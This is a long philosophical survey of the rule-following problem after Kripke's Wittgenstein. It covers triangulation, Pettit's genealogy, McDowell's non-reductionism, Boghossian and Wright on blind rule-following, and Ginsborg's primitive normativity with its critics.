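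A dollar also differs from "+" in that it needs no definite value in trades that nobody could ever make. But "+" is supposed to have a correct answer even for numbers too large for anyone to add, where people have no answers to adjust to one another. Kiesselbach could say that when we call the sum the correct answer, we are taking part in the practice as users of "+" and need no further justification. This would mean refusing the sceptic's request to describe the practice from outside.

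### A second speaker and a shared world

Donald Davidson thought that a creature could have no idea of being mistaken unless it had communicated with another creature. He called the situation that makes this idea possible *triangulation*. Suppose a child says "table" when there is a table in front of her. If we consider only the child, we can't say whether she is responding to the table, to the light reaching her eyes or to something happening in her brain. If her mother is also looking at the table, and each of them responds to the other's responses, we can say that the child is talking about the object they are both responding to.

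Claudine Verheggen accepts this picture but argues that reacting to a shared object is not enough. The table is also brown, wooden and a piece of furniture, and any of these features might prompt the word. The speakers have to settle which one it is by treating some new cases as the same and others as different. To do this they need to distinguish what is the same from what only seems the same, and on this view people acquire that distinction only by talking with others about things they can both respond to. The speakers need not use the same words or belong to a community with a common language.

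The argument is circular, since only creatures that already talk and think can triangulate in this way. Verheggen accepts the circularity because she is not trying to explain meaning in terms of something simpler. Davidson also held that thought and meaning depend on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, if so, a sceptic who attacks one also attacks the other.

It is less clear why the second speaker is essential. Disagreement, like the failed predictions of Blackburn's solitary speaker, shows that something is wrong but not what. If Emma denies that the tomato is red, she may think John is mistaken, or she may use "red" for a narrower range of shades. They have to assume they are talking about the same property before either can treat the disagreement as a sign of error.

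### Why disagreement looks like error

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit tries to explain where this assumption comes from. He imagines creatures much like us but unable to follow rules, and asks which ordinary human practices would lead them to acquire that ability.

They begin with the kind of sensitivity that animals have. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at triangular doors will also peck at triangular doors of other colours. It may even learn to make a sound, "troor", as it pecks. But it never attends to triangularity itself, so it can't try to identify triangles correctly.

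If several of the creatures are going to hunt a certain kind of animal together, each must also think about that kind and assume that the others have it in mind too. They will find it useful to have a name for it, such as "tigroo". But as long as each uses "tigroo" for whatever strikes him as one, neither he nor the others can get it wrong. If one calls an animal a tigroo and another disagrees, they may be puzzled and give up the hunt, but nothing yet forces them to think that either has made a mistake.

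According to Pettit, teaching changes this. Someone who teaches the young to recognise tigroos has to assume that there is something for her and her pupils to recognise, and that they can learn to recognise it. If a trained pupil later disagrees with her, they have to conclude that one of them missed a tigroo or mistook something else for one, rather than that they were tracking different things. Since both are normally reliable, they look for something that could have interfered, such as distance or poor eyesight.

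If the cause isn't obvious, they can ask other people, and whoever is in the minority will usually give way. Pettit normally treats the majority's opinion as evidence of the correct answer, because one person is more likely to be colour-blind than to be the only one who sees a colour properly. He makes an exception for matters of convention, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box, where the majority's opinion does make an answer correct. In time the creatures learn to recognise the usual sources of error and no longer have to check what most people think.

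Alexander Miller has suggested that Pettit's explanation may be circular, because teaching already seems to involve rule-following: a teacher tries to show her pupil the right way to do something. Pettit replies that the creatures need not think about any of these assumptions, but only be disposed to act as if they were true. This answers the worry that they would need philosophical views before they could teach, but the sceptic can object at an earlier stage. Pettit says that the pigeon believes a door is triangular, or that it has "some equivalent property", and the sceptic can ask which property that is. The creatures' training with tigroos likewise fits many patterns.

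Pettit's answer has to rely on dispositions. He accepts that something is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to competent observers when nothing interferes. This is close to Warren's view, but it gives Pettit a better reply to Guardo, who asked why Jones's sober dispositions should set the standard rather than his dispositions on LSD. Pettit can say that speakers themselves treat drugs and bad light as interference, because that is how they explain their disagreements. He still has no obvious way to handle numbers too large for anyone to add, since nobody will ever disagree about their sum.

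Pettit can more easily explain a mistake that everyone shares. He cites a suggestion that earlier generations missed the colour violet, which would explain why it began to appear in paintings only in the 1860s. People could discover later that their ancestors had been unable to see it. Similarly, if everyone forgot to carry, as Smith does, counting marbles would sometimes give them a different total from their written sums. They would have to explain the difference, and could do so by finding the 1 they had failed to carry.

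Smith could make the same discovery alone with his marbles. Pettit thinks a solitary creature could in principle notice that its responses vary, identify what sometimes interferes with them and try to correct for it, though he considers this unlikely. Davidson, by contrast, thought that a creature could not have the idea of a mistake at all without another speaker.

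## Rule-following as a fact that cannot be reduced

Verheggen thinks that no explanation like Pettit's can work, because it will always presuppose that the creatures it describes recognise some standard of correctness. She is a *non-reductionist*, who holds that nobody can explain facts about meaning and rule-following in terms that don't already involve them. If you ask a strict non-reductionist what makes it true that Jones means plus by "+", they will answer that he means plus. On this view, that is a fact about Jones, but it doesn't consist of facts about his behaviour, his brain or his neighbours.

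Colin McGinn argues that Kripke's sceptic has assumed, without saying so, that facts about meaning must consist of facts of some other kind. If so, calling rule-following irreducible challenges that assumption, though it may sound like a refusal to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGinn also notes that Kripke is content to leave meaning unreduced in his other work. The assumption needs a defence, because few people deny that conscious experience exists even though nobody has explained it in physical terms.

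Kripke discusses this position only briefly. He calls it "desperate" because it leaves the state of meaning plus "completely mysterious". Jones can notice a headache, but meaning plus is not a sensation, so it is unclear how he could be confident that he means plus. Kripke also objects that a state of a finite mind would have to settle the answers to infinitely many sums. He cannot see how any finite state could do this, since it seems that someone could always interpret it in a quus-like way.

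### Understanding is not interpretation

McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, traces the second complaint to a mistake that Wittgenstein had already diagnosed, the assumption that understanding "+" always means interpreting something, such as a formula or the memory of a lesson. On that assumption, if Jones can interpret his interpretation in turn, the regress begins and nothing settles what he means. If he can't, he must have reached a last interpretation, which fixes every step by itself and, like a machine in a drawing, can never go wrong.

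Wittgenstein mocks the idea of a last interpretation, and Kripke takes the mockery as support for the paradox. McDowell replies that Wittgenstein is rejecting the assumption that understanding is interpretation, which produces both halves of the dilemma. If that assumption is false, Jones doesn't have to choose between them.

Wittgenstein compares calling something green to shouting "Help!" when drowning. The swimmer doesn't first work out what the word means, because she has learned to react this way. But the comparison may leave nothing except the reaction. McDowell thinks this happens in Wright's early view, on which a community has no standard to meet, so that at bottom there are only people who make similar noises and feel comfortable making them.

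In McDowell's illustration of the problem, a woman asks for a yellow flower. The person who brings her one justifies the choice by saying that all the bystanders approved of it. She could reply that she had not asked for a flower everyone would approve of.

McDowell's own solution is that someone who reacts without thinking can still be following a rule if the reaction belongs to a custom, as following signposts does. Wittgenstein says that to use a word without a justification is not to use it "without right" (§289). McDowell takes this to mean that standards still apply after reasons have run out, and that philosophers should not try to explain those standards in more basic terms.

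Blackburn's sceptic would object that any custom fits many rules. That is true of a custom described only as a pattern of noises and movements. McDowell can describe it as the custom of calling green things "green", which leaves no doubt about the rule, but only because the description already uses the notions the sceptic wants explained. Critics have accused McDowell of opposite faults. Marie McGinn asks whether he has brought back a form of platonism, the view that rules have their requirements independently of us. Dodd (2023), in *‘Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity’*, finds the position unacceptably idealist, meaning roughly that it makes those requirements depend too much on us. McDowell answers that the charge of platonism assumes philosophers owe a constructive account of what meaning consists in.

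### Whether anything is left to explain

Barry Stroud argues that nobody could give the sceptic what he wants. The sceptic wants facts that someone could recognise without already understanding a language, and rules that would tell her what it is correct to say given those facts. Together they would have to "get us into language in the first place". But if we gave someone with no language a complete list of the facts about Jones and a manual for working out what he means, she couldn't read the manual, and anyone who could read it would already have a language. Sellars raised the same difficulty about a child's first language.

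This seems right about facts that are supposed to instruct a speaker, but it is less effective against someone who only wants to know what makes 125 the right answer. A theorist who already speaks a language might explain how creatures without one could come to have standards, just as biologists use their eyes to study how sight evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point, that the extensionality condition alone raises the question of what makes standards of correctness possible.

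McDowell thinks that even this question may seem urgent only to people who still hold a mistaken picture. On this view, called *quietism*, the task is to get rid of the picture, after which there is nothing more to explain. Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following Without Reasons*, attributes quietism to Wittgenstein and at first finds it baffling. Wittgenstein says that agreement doesn't decide what a rule requires, since everyone can be wrong, and that the rule doesn't lay down its own applications like rails. He adds that without widespread agreement there would be no requirements at all. Wright asks, "How can he possibly have thought that this was enough?", since it rules out two accounts of what a requirement consists in without saying what it does consist in.

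Other non-reductionists think they can say more. Verheggen gives up on defining meaning but still looks for informative conditions that any speaker must meet, such as triangulation with a second speaker and a shared world. Child develops Wittgenstein's idea of *using* something as a rule. A statute book and an anthropologist's report might contain the same statement about how the people of a country deal with thieves, but a judge uses only the statute to decide on a sentence. If she departs from the statute, she has made a mistake, whereas if she departs from the report, the report needs correcting, as with the predictions about Uranus. Child has not reduced rule-following to anything else, because using something as a rule already involves rule-following. But his account does distinguish the judge from Uranus, which doesn't use anything as a rule.

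### Knowing what one means

Kripke's first complaint, about how Jones could know what he means, led Wright to a more ambitious proposal, in which he compares meaning something with intending something. *Blind Rule-Following* (Boghossian, 2012) gives the example of Doron, who can say straight away, without running through all the rules, that he wants to play chess. He doesn't need evidence for this, any more than he needs evidence that he has a headache. Yet if he turned out not to understand the rules, we would no longer believe him. Doron therefore knows his state of mind in the way he knows a sensation, but his later behaviour can count against it, as it can with a disposition.

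Wright suggests that Doron's judgement about what he intends, if made in suitable conditions, helps to determine what he intends rather than detecting a fact that was already there. In the same way, what Jones means by "+" would depend on his best judgement about what he means. This would explain why speakers normally have authority about what they mean. It might also help with Smith, who never carries. He would presumably judge that he means addition, so 28 would be a mistake even though he always gives that answer.

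Boghossian objects that the judgement "I mean addition" also has content, and something must make it a judgement about addition rather than quaddition. If a further judgement does this, the same question arises about that judgement. If something else does, then not all content depends on judgement. Boghossian doesn't think this refutes the proposal outright, and Wright takes the notion of judgement as basic. But anyone who accepts the proposal on those terms explains Jones's authority over his meaning by relying on thoughts whose content remains unexplained.

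### How a rule guides someone

Suppose the sceptic grants that Jones simply means plus. It is still unclear how meaning plus gets him from 68 + 57 to 125. Wittgenstein imagines a rule that traces the lines along which people are to follow it "through the whole of space", and then asks, "how would it help?" (§219). Boghossian takes this question to raise a problem distinct from Kripke's, one that would remain even if Jones's thoughts and intentions had perfectly definite contents.

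Boghossian's example is someone who answers an email as soon as it arrives. She may be following a rule of answering every email immediately, or she may just happen to have answered this one immediately. She is following the rule only if it is her reason for answering. If a colleague who believed in prompt replies had programmed her brain to send them, the rule would help to explain what she did, but it would not be her reason. Similarly, Boghossian says, a calculator's programming helps to explain its output but is not its reason for producing it.

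A person also isn't following a rule just because it applies to her. Someone who bets all her money on 36 because of a hunch can be criticized as irrational, though she may not have been following any rule.

There is an obvious model of how a rule gives someone a reason:

- Rule: In circumstances C, do A.
- Premise: These are circumstances C.
- Conclusion: Do A.

Wright calls this the *modus ponens* model, after the logical rule for inferring "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". It fits castling in chess very well. The rule says that a player may castle if, among other things, neither her king nor the rook has moved and the squares between them are empty. She looks at the board, remembers the game so far, and concludes that she may castle. The model also explains how she can know the rule perfectly and still break it, for example by forgetting that she moved her king and moved it back.

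Now apply the model to the word "green":

- Rule: If something is green, you may call it "green".
- Premise: This leaf is green.
- Conclusion: You may call this leaf "green".

Boghossian locates the difficulty in the step to the conclusion. This step is an inference, and inferring is itself following a rule, roughly that one may draw a conclusion like this from premises like these. According to the model, the speaker can follow that rule only by noticing that she has premises of the right kind and inferring that she may draw the conclusion. This second inference needs a third, and so on, so she would never get as far as calling the leaf "green".

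Lewis Carroll published a similar puzzle in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). According to Boghossian, Carroll's puzzle is about how we could justify our rules of logic, whereas Boghossian's is about how anyone could follow a rule of inference at all, even a bad one. Supposing that the reasoning is unconscious doesn't help because, as Wright (2012) points out in *Replies Part I*, an infinite series of inferences is as impossible for the parts of a mind as for a person.

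Boghossian concludes that at least one of these claims must be false:

- People can follow rules.
- To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
- To accept a rule is to be in a state of mind with a general content.
- To act on such a state, one has to infer what it requires in the case at hand.
- To infer is to follow a rule.

Boghossian can't comfortably give up the first claim, because he reached this point by deductive reasoning, which he takes to be a case of following rules. He could give up the third if accepting a rule were just a disposition, but he thinks Kripke's objections rule that out. That leaves the fourth. Perhaps a general rule can be someone's reason for acting without any inference in between, though he says it is not obvious that we can make sense of this.

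Wright finds a separate problem in the premise. Before the speaker can use the rule for "green" (Wright's own example is "red"), she has to judge that the leaf is green, and that judgment requires the concept *green* itself. Castling doesn't raise this problem, because someone who has never heard of castling can still see that the squares are empty. The model therefore implies that children can already think of things as green and only have to learn what to call them. According to Wittgenstein, St Augustine pictures learning to speak in this way, as if the child were a traveller who already had a language, "only not this one" (§32).

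Wright takes Wittgenstein to hold that, for many concepts, having the concept consists in being able to use the word for it. If so, a speaker has no earlier judgement to apply the rule to. Wright concludes that in basic cases like this, people "are not really guided by" anything. We can still say that she knows the rule for "green", but her knowledge is her ability to use the word, so it does not explain that ability.

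Wright thinks that when Wittgenstein says he obeys the rule "blindly" (§219), he means that he has no independent grasp of the situation from which he could reason his way to a response. He does not mean that he obeys it quickly, since sighted people also recognise many things instantly. A speaker who follows rules blindly is still rational, in Wright's view, because she acts intentionally and is willing to accept correction.

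The argument depends on a view about language and thought that, as Wright admits, many philosophers no longer find compelling. If children can think of leaves as green before they can talk, the rule for the word does have something to work on. But we can then ask what guides a child in thinking of the leaf as green, and she can't always apply one concept by first applying another. Rejecting Wright's view of language may therefore only change the point at which guidance gives out. (It may not be a point at which anyone is following a rule, since Wright leaves open whether applying a concept in thought involves rules at all.)

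If the look of the leaf guides her only as a bare sensation, she needs a rule connecting it with the word, and the model applies again. McDowell later argued, in *Mind and World* (1994), that experience already involves concepts, so the leaf's looking green to her can directly give her a reason. Wright thinks that anyone who wants experience to supply reasons for basic judgements has to say this. But he doubts that experience could involve the concept *green* before she makes any judgement, unless the concept somehow applied itself.

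### Guidance without inference

Alexander Miller rejects both problems in *Blind rule-following and the ‘antinomy of pure reason’* (2015). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a person can apply a rule immediately, with no further rule between accepting it and acting on it. Someone who has learned to use "green" sees the leaf and calls it green because that is what the rule requires. She needs neither a rule of inference nor a rule for applying some earlier concept. She can do this because other people have trained her in a practice of following such rules. Miller uses "training" and "practice" in a sense that already involves meaning, and he doesn't think philosophers can explain them any further.

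Something like this has to be true if anyone ever acts for a reason, because nobody could act if every step from a reason to an action needed another step in between. Wright accepts this for ordinary intentions. But he finds Boghossian's similar suggestion about rules "too difficult", because a person with a general rule must somehow apply it to each new case, and he sees no way to do that without inference. He thinks it more plausible that inference is not always rule-following. At some level, a rational person must have what Wright calls "brute rationality" and simply make the inferences that logic permits, without first checking that they are permitted.

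It is harder to say what immediate guidance adds to a trained reaction. Two speakers might both say "green" as soon as they see a leaf, one guided by the rule and the other merely conditioned, like a parrot. Miller can't distinguish them by saying that the first reasoned, but he could say that she will take the word back if she finds that a green lamp was shining on a white leaf, and that she can cite the rule if asked why she said it.

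But if guidance is only such further dispositions, Miller's position is close to Horwich's. Horwich thinks speakers conform to something like laws of nature, as falling stones do, though speakers also criticise and correct what they do. Wright objects that this is regularity, not rule-following. If guidance is something more, Miller has told us when people have it but not what it is. Hannah Ginsborg similarly complains that such a view cannot explain how anyone learns to follow rules.

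Miller could reply, with Stroud, that asking for more explanation is asking to get outside language. I don't think this is enough, because we could say more about guidance in terms that involve meaning, as Child does about using a statute. Miller gives us good reason to believe that some guidance is immediate, but names that guidance without explaining it.

Wright's alternative also has a drawback. People normally distinguish doing the right thing from doing it for the right reasons, as they distinguish courage from recklessness. If nothing guides our most basic judgements, this distinction does not apply to them. One could reply that a tennis player's choice of shot shows skill whether or not the player reasons about it, and that judging a leaf to be green is a skill of the same kind. Wright takes this defence seriously, but still calls losing the distinction "a major loss".

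## Primitive normativity: taking a step to fit before knowing the rule

If Wright is correct, nothing guides people when they call a leaf green, and it is hard to say how they differ from a well-trained parrot. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, describes a difference that doesn't depend on guidance. She argues that people can regard a step as appropriate, given what went before, without recognising any rule that requires it. She calls this kind of appropriateness *primitive normativity*.

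Ginsborg is looking for a middle way between dispositionalism and non-reductionism. A dispositionalist can predict that Jones will answer 125. But salt's disposition to dissolve in water doesn't mean that it ought to dissolve, and it is unclear why a disposition to give sums should be any different. A non-reductionist starts from a state that already has a standard built into it, but can't easily explain why people who mean plus go on to give sums. Ginsborg wants to explain meaning by something more basic that still includes an "ought".

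### The child who says 42

Imagine a child who can recite the numbers well into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos. She gets to 40 and says 42 without hesitating. Someone asks why she didn't say 43.

If a child learned to count by twos through addition problems (2 and 2, then 4 and 2, and so on), she can justify saying 42 after 40 by a rule she already had. She can reply that she was adding two, and that 40 and two make 42. But Ginsborg asks us to imagine a child who learned only from examples, as children learn to count by ones. Children memorise the numbers up to 19 and then the tens, and eventually they can recite stretches they have never memorised. Nobody tells them to add one to the previous number. A child could learn "2, 4, 6, 8" in the same way, and say 42 after 40 even if a question about adding 2 to 40 would mean nothing to her.

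This child may have no idea what saying 42 after 40 has in common with saying 40 after 38. Still, she would plausibly be puzzled if someone suggested 43, and insist that 42 "came next" or "belonged" there. She would be just as sure of this as a child who could cite the rule. She takes 42 to fit the series of numbers she has already said.

The example also works with colors instead of numbers. Another child, who doesn't yet have the concept *green*, copies an adult who is putting green things of various shapes in a box. She picks up a green spoon and regards it as belonging in the box, but she regards a blue spoon as not belonging there. She can't be following the rule "put all the green things in the same box", because she would need the concept *green* to grasp it.

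Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, finds the same idea in Wittgenstein. His learners copy numerals, continue rows of dots and dashes, and clap when their teacher claps, which even a baby can do. The pupil of §185 is still learning arithmetic, so it would be odd to say he is applying a rule he has already grasped. In *Zettel*, a collection of Wittgenstein's remarks, an imagined speaker suggests that someone continuing a series must have an intuitive grasp of its rule. Wittgenstein asks why the person must grasp the rule, and not simply "how he now ought to go on".

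### What the parrot lacks

Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to say "green" when it sees something green. The training explains why the parrot says "green" rather than the German "grün", but not how it goes on to new cases. If everything the trainer used was green, opaque and inedible, the parrot could have learned to respond only to things with all three features. But a typical parrot will also say "green" to a green apple or a translucent green cup, because it has an inborn tendency to go on from such training by colour.

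Ginsborg thinks that training and natural tendencies also explain why the child says 42. No training short of explicit instructions would get a normal child to go on from 40 to 43. So the child differs from the parrot in taking what she does to be appropriate to what went before, not in being more reliable or having some extra cause of her behaviour. She takes 42 to be appropriate because her nature leads her to say it, and this awareness isn't what makes her say it.

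There are two obvious alternatives to this description. Perhaps the child is only a more refined parrot, and her apparent sense of appropriateness is a mixture of feelings, such as pleasure at an adult's approval. Or perhaps she has already grasped the rule and simply can't put it into words. Ginsborg admits that she can't definitively rule out either, but she argues that both make it hard to see how children could acquire concepts by counting and sorting. If the child needs the concept *green* before she can sort, then sorting shows that she has the concept but can't be how she got it. If she is only learning to respond reliably, then getting better at it needn't bring her closer to the concept, unless having the concept is just being able to tell green things from other things. Seeing the green things as belonging together would help her acquire it.

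This is a good reason to want something between the parrot and the fluent speaker. It is weaker evidence that children have it, since they might acquire concepts another way, for example by learning to give reasons, as Sellars and Brandom think.

Ginsborg allows that the rule "add two" may be stored somewhere in the child's brain, as a psychologist might say, and in the parrot's too. But the child has no access to a rule stored in this way, so it can't be her reason for thinking that 42 fits.

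Another suggestion is that she is following a more general rule, "do the same as before". The sceptic could then say that by "same" she meant *quame*, where doing the quame after 40 requires her to say 43. Ginsborg adds that children learn the word "same" too. Adults get them to match colours and shapes and to continue patterns, and the children have to see that the word fits each new case. They do this before they have the concept *same*, so they can't be relying on that concept to know how to go on.

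### Reversing Kripke's order

Kripke's sceptic asks Jones what fact made him mean plus, and why he is so confident that he should now answer 125. Kripke assumes that Jones's confidence in the answer depends on his confidence about what he meant. If so, Jones can't defend 125 until he has shown that he meant plus, which the sceptic argues he can't do.

Ginsborg rejects this assumption, which she thinks none of Kripke's critics had challenged. Jones and the sceptic agree that in the past he answered 5 to "2 plus 3", 12 to "7 plus 5", and so on. In her view, 125 is the appropriate way to go on from those answers whatever Jones meant by them, even if he meant nothing. Jones can say so before he has said anything about meaning, just as the child can say that 42 comes after 40 without saying which rule she was following.

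Ginsborg thinks people are entitled to find these answers appropriate, in addition to tending to do so. If a child who has counted by twos up to 40 asks what comes next, anyone would tell her 42, without first asking whether she was adding two each time.

This also gives Ginsborg a reply to Kripke's remark about intelligence tests. He says infinitely many rules fit the series 2, 4, 6, 8, so there is no uniquely appropriate next number. She accepts that many rules fit but objects to the inference, because it assumes that a number can be appropriate only by conforming to some rule.

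According to Miller's *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024), Ginsborg has since compared the sceptic's argument to Descartes's argument about dreaming. Descartes worries that if he doesn't know he is awake, he doesn't know he is sitting by the fire. The sceptic argues that if Jones doesn't know he meant plus, he doesn't know that 125 accords with his earlier uses of "+". Since nobody can mean anything by a sign without knowing how to go on using it, the sceptic concludes that Jones means nothing by "+". Ginsborg blocks this argument at its first step. Miller thinks the comparison misreads Kripke, because the sceptic's questions about knowledge are only a dramatic device. Even if he is right, Ginsborg still has a proposal, because she goes on in her 2011 paper to say what fact makes Jones mean plus.

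### What it is to mean plus

Slightly simplified, Ginsborg's definition runs like this:

Jones means plus by "+" if he is disposed to answer "+" questions with the sum and to regard each answer, as he gives it, as appropriate to his earlier uses of "+".

The first half of this is ordinary dispositionalism. The second half is meant to explain how Jones can make a mistake. Suppose he forgets to carry and writes 115. He has failed to do what he was disposed to do, but so has salt that doesn't dissolve because the water is already saturated, and nobody says the salt has made a mistake. Jones has also failed to do what he was disposed to *regard as appropriate*, and Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make sense of calling 115 a mistake. It is a mistake for Jones himself, and not only for an observer or a teacher, because he is disposed to regard 125 as appropriate.

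The definition also helps explain how Jones can mean something that covers infinitely many sums. Although he can't have all the answers in mind, he can be disposed to regard each one as appropriate when it comes up. Ginsborg (2020), in *Going on as one ought*, finds a hint of this in Wittgenstein's remark that the teacher would have said 1002 if asked (§187).

Ginsborg's "ought" here only lets us describe Jones's answers as correct or mistaken, rather than just as sums or not sums. It doesn't give him a reason to say 125, since people sometimes have excellent reasons to use a word incorrectly. Nor does meaning plus today commit him to answering 125 tomorrow, because he might mean something else by then. Ginsborg (2012), in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, distinguishes this "ought" both from one that gives speakers reasons and from one that we can explain in terms of truth.

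Ginsborg applies the same definition to rules and concepts. To grasp the rule "add two" is to be reliably disposed to count by twos while taking each number to be appropriate. A child who can do this therefore already follows the rule, even if she can't state it. Ginsborg denies that this makes the child's sense of appropriateness depend on the rule. She argues that the child grasps the rule because she has the disposition and the awareness that goes with it, and that these can explain her grasp of the rule even if they always occur together with it.

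### Appropriate, but not yet correct

Ginsborg's account risks being circular. She explains mistakes in terms of meaning, and meaning in terms of appropriateness. If calling 42 "appropriate" already implied that 43 would be a mistake, she would be explaining mistakes in terms of mistakes.

Ginsborg therefore contrasts "appropriate" only with "not appropriate". Mistakes are not appropriate, but neither are words someone utters at random, which aren't correct or incorrect. The child who says 42 has to deny that 43 is appropriate. But if another child says 43, she doesn't have to think he has made a mistake, since he may not be counting by twos. To think he has made a mistake, she has to assume something more, for example that he too is disposed to regard 42 as appropriate.

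Ginsborg's own examples make the distinction somewhat harder to maintain, though it is clear enough in theory. In one, a child is using Cuisenaire rods, wooden rods whose lengths are proportional to the numbers from one to ten. She has laid out the rods for two, four, six and eight, and is sure that the ten comes next. She thinks that another child who reaches for the nine is going on "wrong", though she hasn't yet grasped that each rod is two units longer than the last. Ginsborg puts "wrong" in quotation marks, but the child would probably mean the word without qualification.

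The difference between the two notions is clearer if we suppose the sceptic is right that Jones now means quus by "+" without realising it. He is disposed to answer 5 to 68 + 57 and to take 5 to be appropriate, though every sum he has done so far involved numbers below 57. Given what he means, he uses "+" correctly if he answers 5, and 125 would be a mistake. But Ginsborg says that, in the primitive sense, 125 is still the appropriate way to go on from his earlier answers, and 5 isn't.

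Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, asks whether taking a response to be appropriate means detecting that it is appropriate or making it so. The quus case suggests that it means detecting, because if Jones could make 5 appropriate by taking it to be, he wouldn't be going wrong in any sense. But if he is to detect what is appropriate, there must be a fact that 125 fits his earlier answers, and it can't depend on what he meant or on what he now finds fitting. The most pressing objection to Ginsborg is that she doesn't say what this fact consists in.

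### The child who says 43

Suppose a second child has had the same lessons, says 43 after 40, and finds 43 just as fitting as the first child finds 42. Siding with the first child seems arbitrary.

Ginsborg replies that the two children's claims are not equally good. Intuitively, 42 is appropriate and 43 isn't, and in her view this intuition overrides any theoretical inclination to treat the claims as equal. She has no principle to support the intuition, because any such principle would be a rule. She compares this to the philosopher Bernard Williams's point that people who believe every human being deserves equal consideration needn't give up that belief just because others reject it, even if no neutral argument would persuade those who do.

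Ginsborg treats a more gifted child in the same way. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, this child says 30, 32, 126, 128. The full sequence consists of the numbers on either side of the Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7, 31 and 127. The child may be a mathematical genius, but Ginsborg says that she owes the tester an explanation, while a child who says 10 does not. If the gifted child had no inclination at all to say 10, we could even conclude that something was wrong with her mathematical abilities.

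Most people would probably agree about both children. The comparison with ethics helps to show that we may go on trusting our intuition even though someone could disagree, but it does less to show that the intuition is true. A community that found 43 fitting could say about us everything that Ginsborg says about the second child, and feel just as entitled to say it. Kripke had the same difficulty with Jones's neighbours when they all began to answer 5.

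Ginsborg could answer that this only repeats the demand for justification that she has already rejected. She says that Kripke never argues against primitive appropriateness, because he doesn't consider it. That seems true, but a later sceptic could still ask the question.

### The word "appropriate"

The sceptic can also question what Jones is thinking when he takes each of his answers to be appropriate. Reiland mentions a version of this objection that uses the concept *quorrect*. To take an answer to be quorrect is to take it to be correct until a certain time and not correct after that. Something has to make it the case that Jones thinks of 125 as correct rather than quorrect.

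Adrian Haddock raises a related worry about a regress. If children learn "same" by recognising that the word correctly applies to new cases, they would seem to learn "correct" in the same way. They would then already need the concept *correct* to acquire it.

Ginsborg replies that "right" and "wrong" have a different role in teaching. When a teacher says "That's right", the tone and gesture encourage the child to continue, and "No!" holds her back. The child doesn't have to learn what these signs mean, any more than she has to learn to look where a hand is pointing. So she can recognise that she should write 1002 before she has learned any word for what she recognises. Reiland suggests that Ginsborg could go further and say that the concept of correctness is inborn.

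These replies deal with the regress, which is about learning. They don't explain what makes the child's thought a thought about correctness, and an inborn concept needs a definite content as much as a learned one. Ginsborg accepts something close to this. She says her account is only partly reductive, because it assumes one attitude with a content of its own, that of taking a response to be appropriate.

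Miller (2019), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, argues that Ginsborg can't maintain this position because her account threatens to collapse into either full non-reductionism or plain dispositionalism. He sees no reason to prefer it to the non-reductionism of Stroud and McDowell. But her account has the advantage of assuming less than theirs. They take the concept *green* and the rule "add two" as given, while she takes only a single attitude as given and uses it to explain how a child could acquire such concepts and rules. How much of an advantage this is depends on whether someone can have that attitude without already having the concepts and rules it is meant to explain.

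### Finite abilities and regular mistakes

Because half of Ginsborg's definition is dispositionalist, it also raises the problems of large numbers and of error. Ginsborg assumes that dispositionalists can solve them, and defends this assumption in *Inside and Outside Language* (2011). Reiland reports that she relies on the idea that every disposition shows itself only in ideal conditions. Miller replies that nobody can specify the right conditions for Jones without mentioning what he means or intends.

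Adding a sense of appropriateness doesn't make these problems easier. Jones can't find the sum of two numbers appropriate if he would die before hearing them both. And when he absent-mindedly writes 115, he presumably finds 115 appropriate. His mistake is that he didn't do what he would have regarded as appropriate if nothing had interfered, so Guardo can again ask why the undisturbed response should set the standard. The sense of appropriateness also doesn't distinguish between rules that always give the same answers, such as "double the number" and "add the number to itself".

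Smith never carries, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19 and finds that answer appropriate. Ginsborg's definition seems to imply that he means addition without carrying, so that 28 is no mistake. The simplest dispositional theory implies the same, but Ginsborg can criticise Smith in a way that theory can't. If he learned from teachers who carried, 28 doesn't fit the answers they showed him. He would then be in the same position as the Jones who means quus without knowing it, using the sign correctly by his own standard but failing to go on as he ought.

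### What counts as going before

This reply depends on whose earlier uses count. According to Miller's 2024 chapter, Ginsborg counts every use a speaker has observed, including uses by parents and teachers. Miller sees three difficulties with this.

The first is that people don't remember their earlier uses. Hardly anyone could list how they have used "+" in the past 24 hours, let alone how their parents used it. If Jones has no beliefs about these uses, it is strange to say that he knows what fits them. He could easily say that he has always used "+" to mean addition, but that would describe his earlier uses by what they meant.

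A listener can tell that a chord fits a song without remembering the song bar by bar, and Jones may recognise fit in the same way. But then he is responding to whatever his earlier uses have left behind in him, and the sceptic will ask whether that favours plus or quus.

Miller also points out that no two speakers have the same history with "+", though all of them ought to answer 125. This objection seems less serious, because 42 fits what each child has said even if one has counted by twos from 2 to 40 and another only from 20 to 40.

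The remaining difficulty concerns past mistakes. A real child's series is likely to look something like this:

2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, …, 40

It isn't obvious that 42 fits this series if the 15 is included. Miller thinks that if Ginsborg ignores the 15 because it was a mistake, she is relying on the rule "add two", which was supposed to come later.

She has a partial answer, since one can see without a rule that 15 didn't fit the numbers before it. Most people who saw the list would probably still say 42. But suppose the child slips more and more often. At some point it becomes unclear whether she is counting by twos badly or doing something else well. Intuitions about what fits probably wouldn't settle the question, but someone who knew which rule the child was following could settle it at once.

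### Using words without guidance

Kripke requires that what Jones means guide him to 125 and justify that answer. Miller objects that Ginsborg wrongly gives up this idea, but Ginsborg thinks it was never plausible. Kripke says that people ordinarily suppose they are following directions they once gave themselves. That might be true of someone working through a long sum, but people don't seem to suppose this when they call something a table. Ginsborg also thinks that Wittgenstein's question in §186, whether the teacher meant every one of infinitely many steps, counts only against the idea that meaning guides people from step to step, and that the teacher could still have meant 1002.

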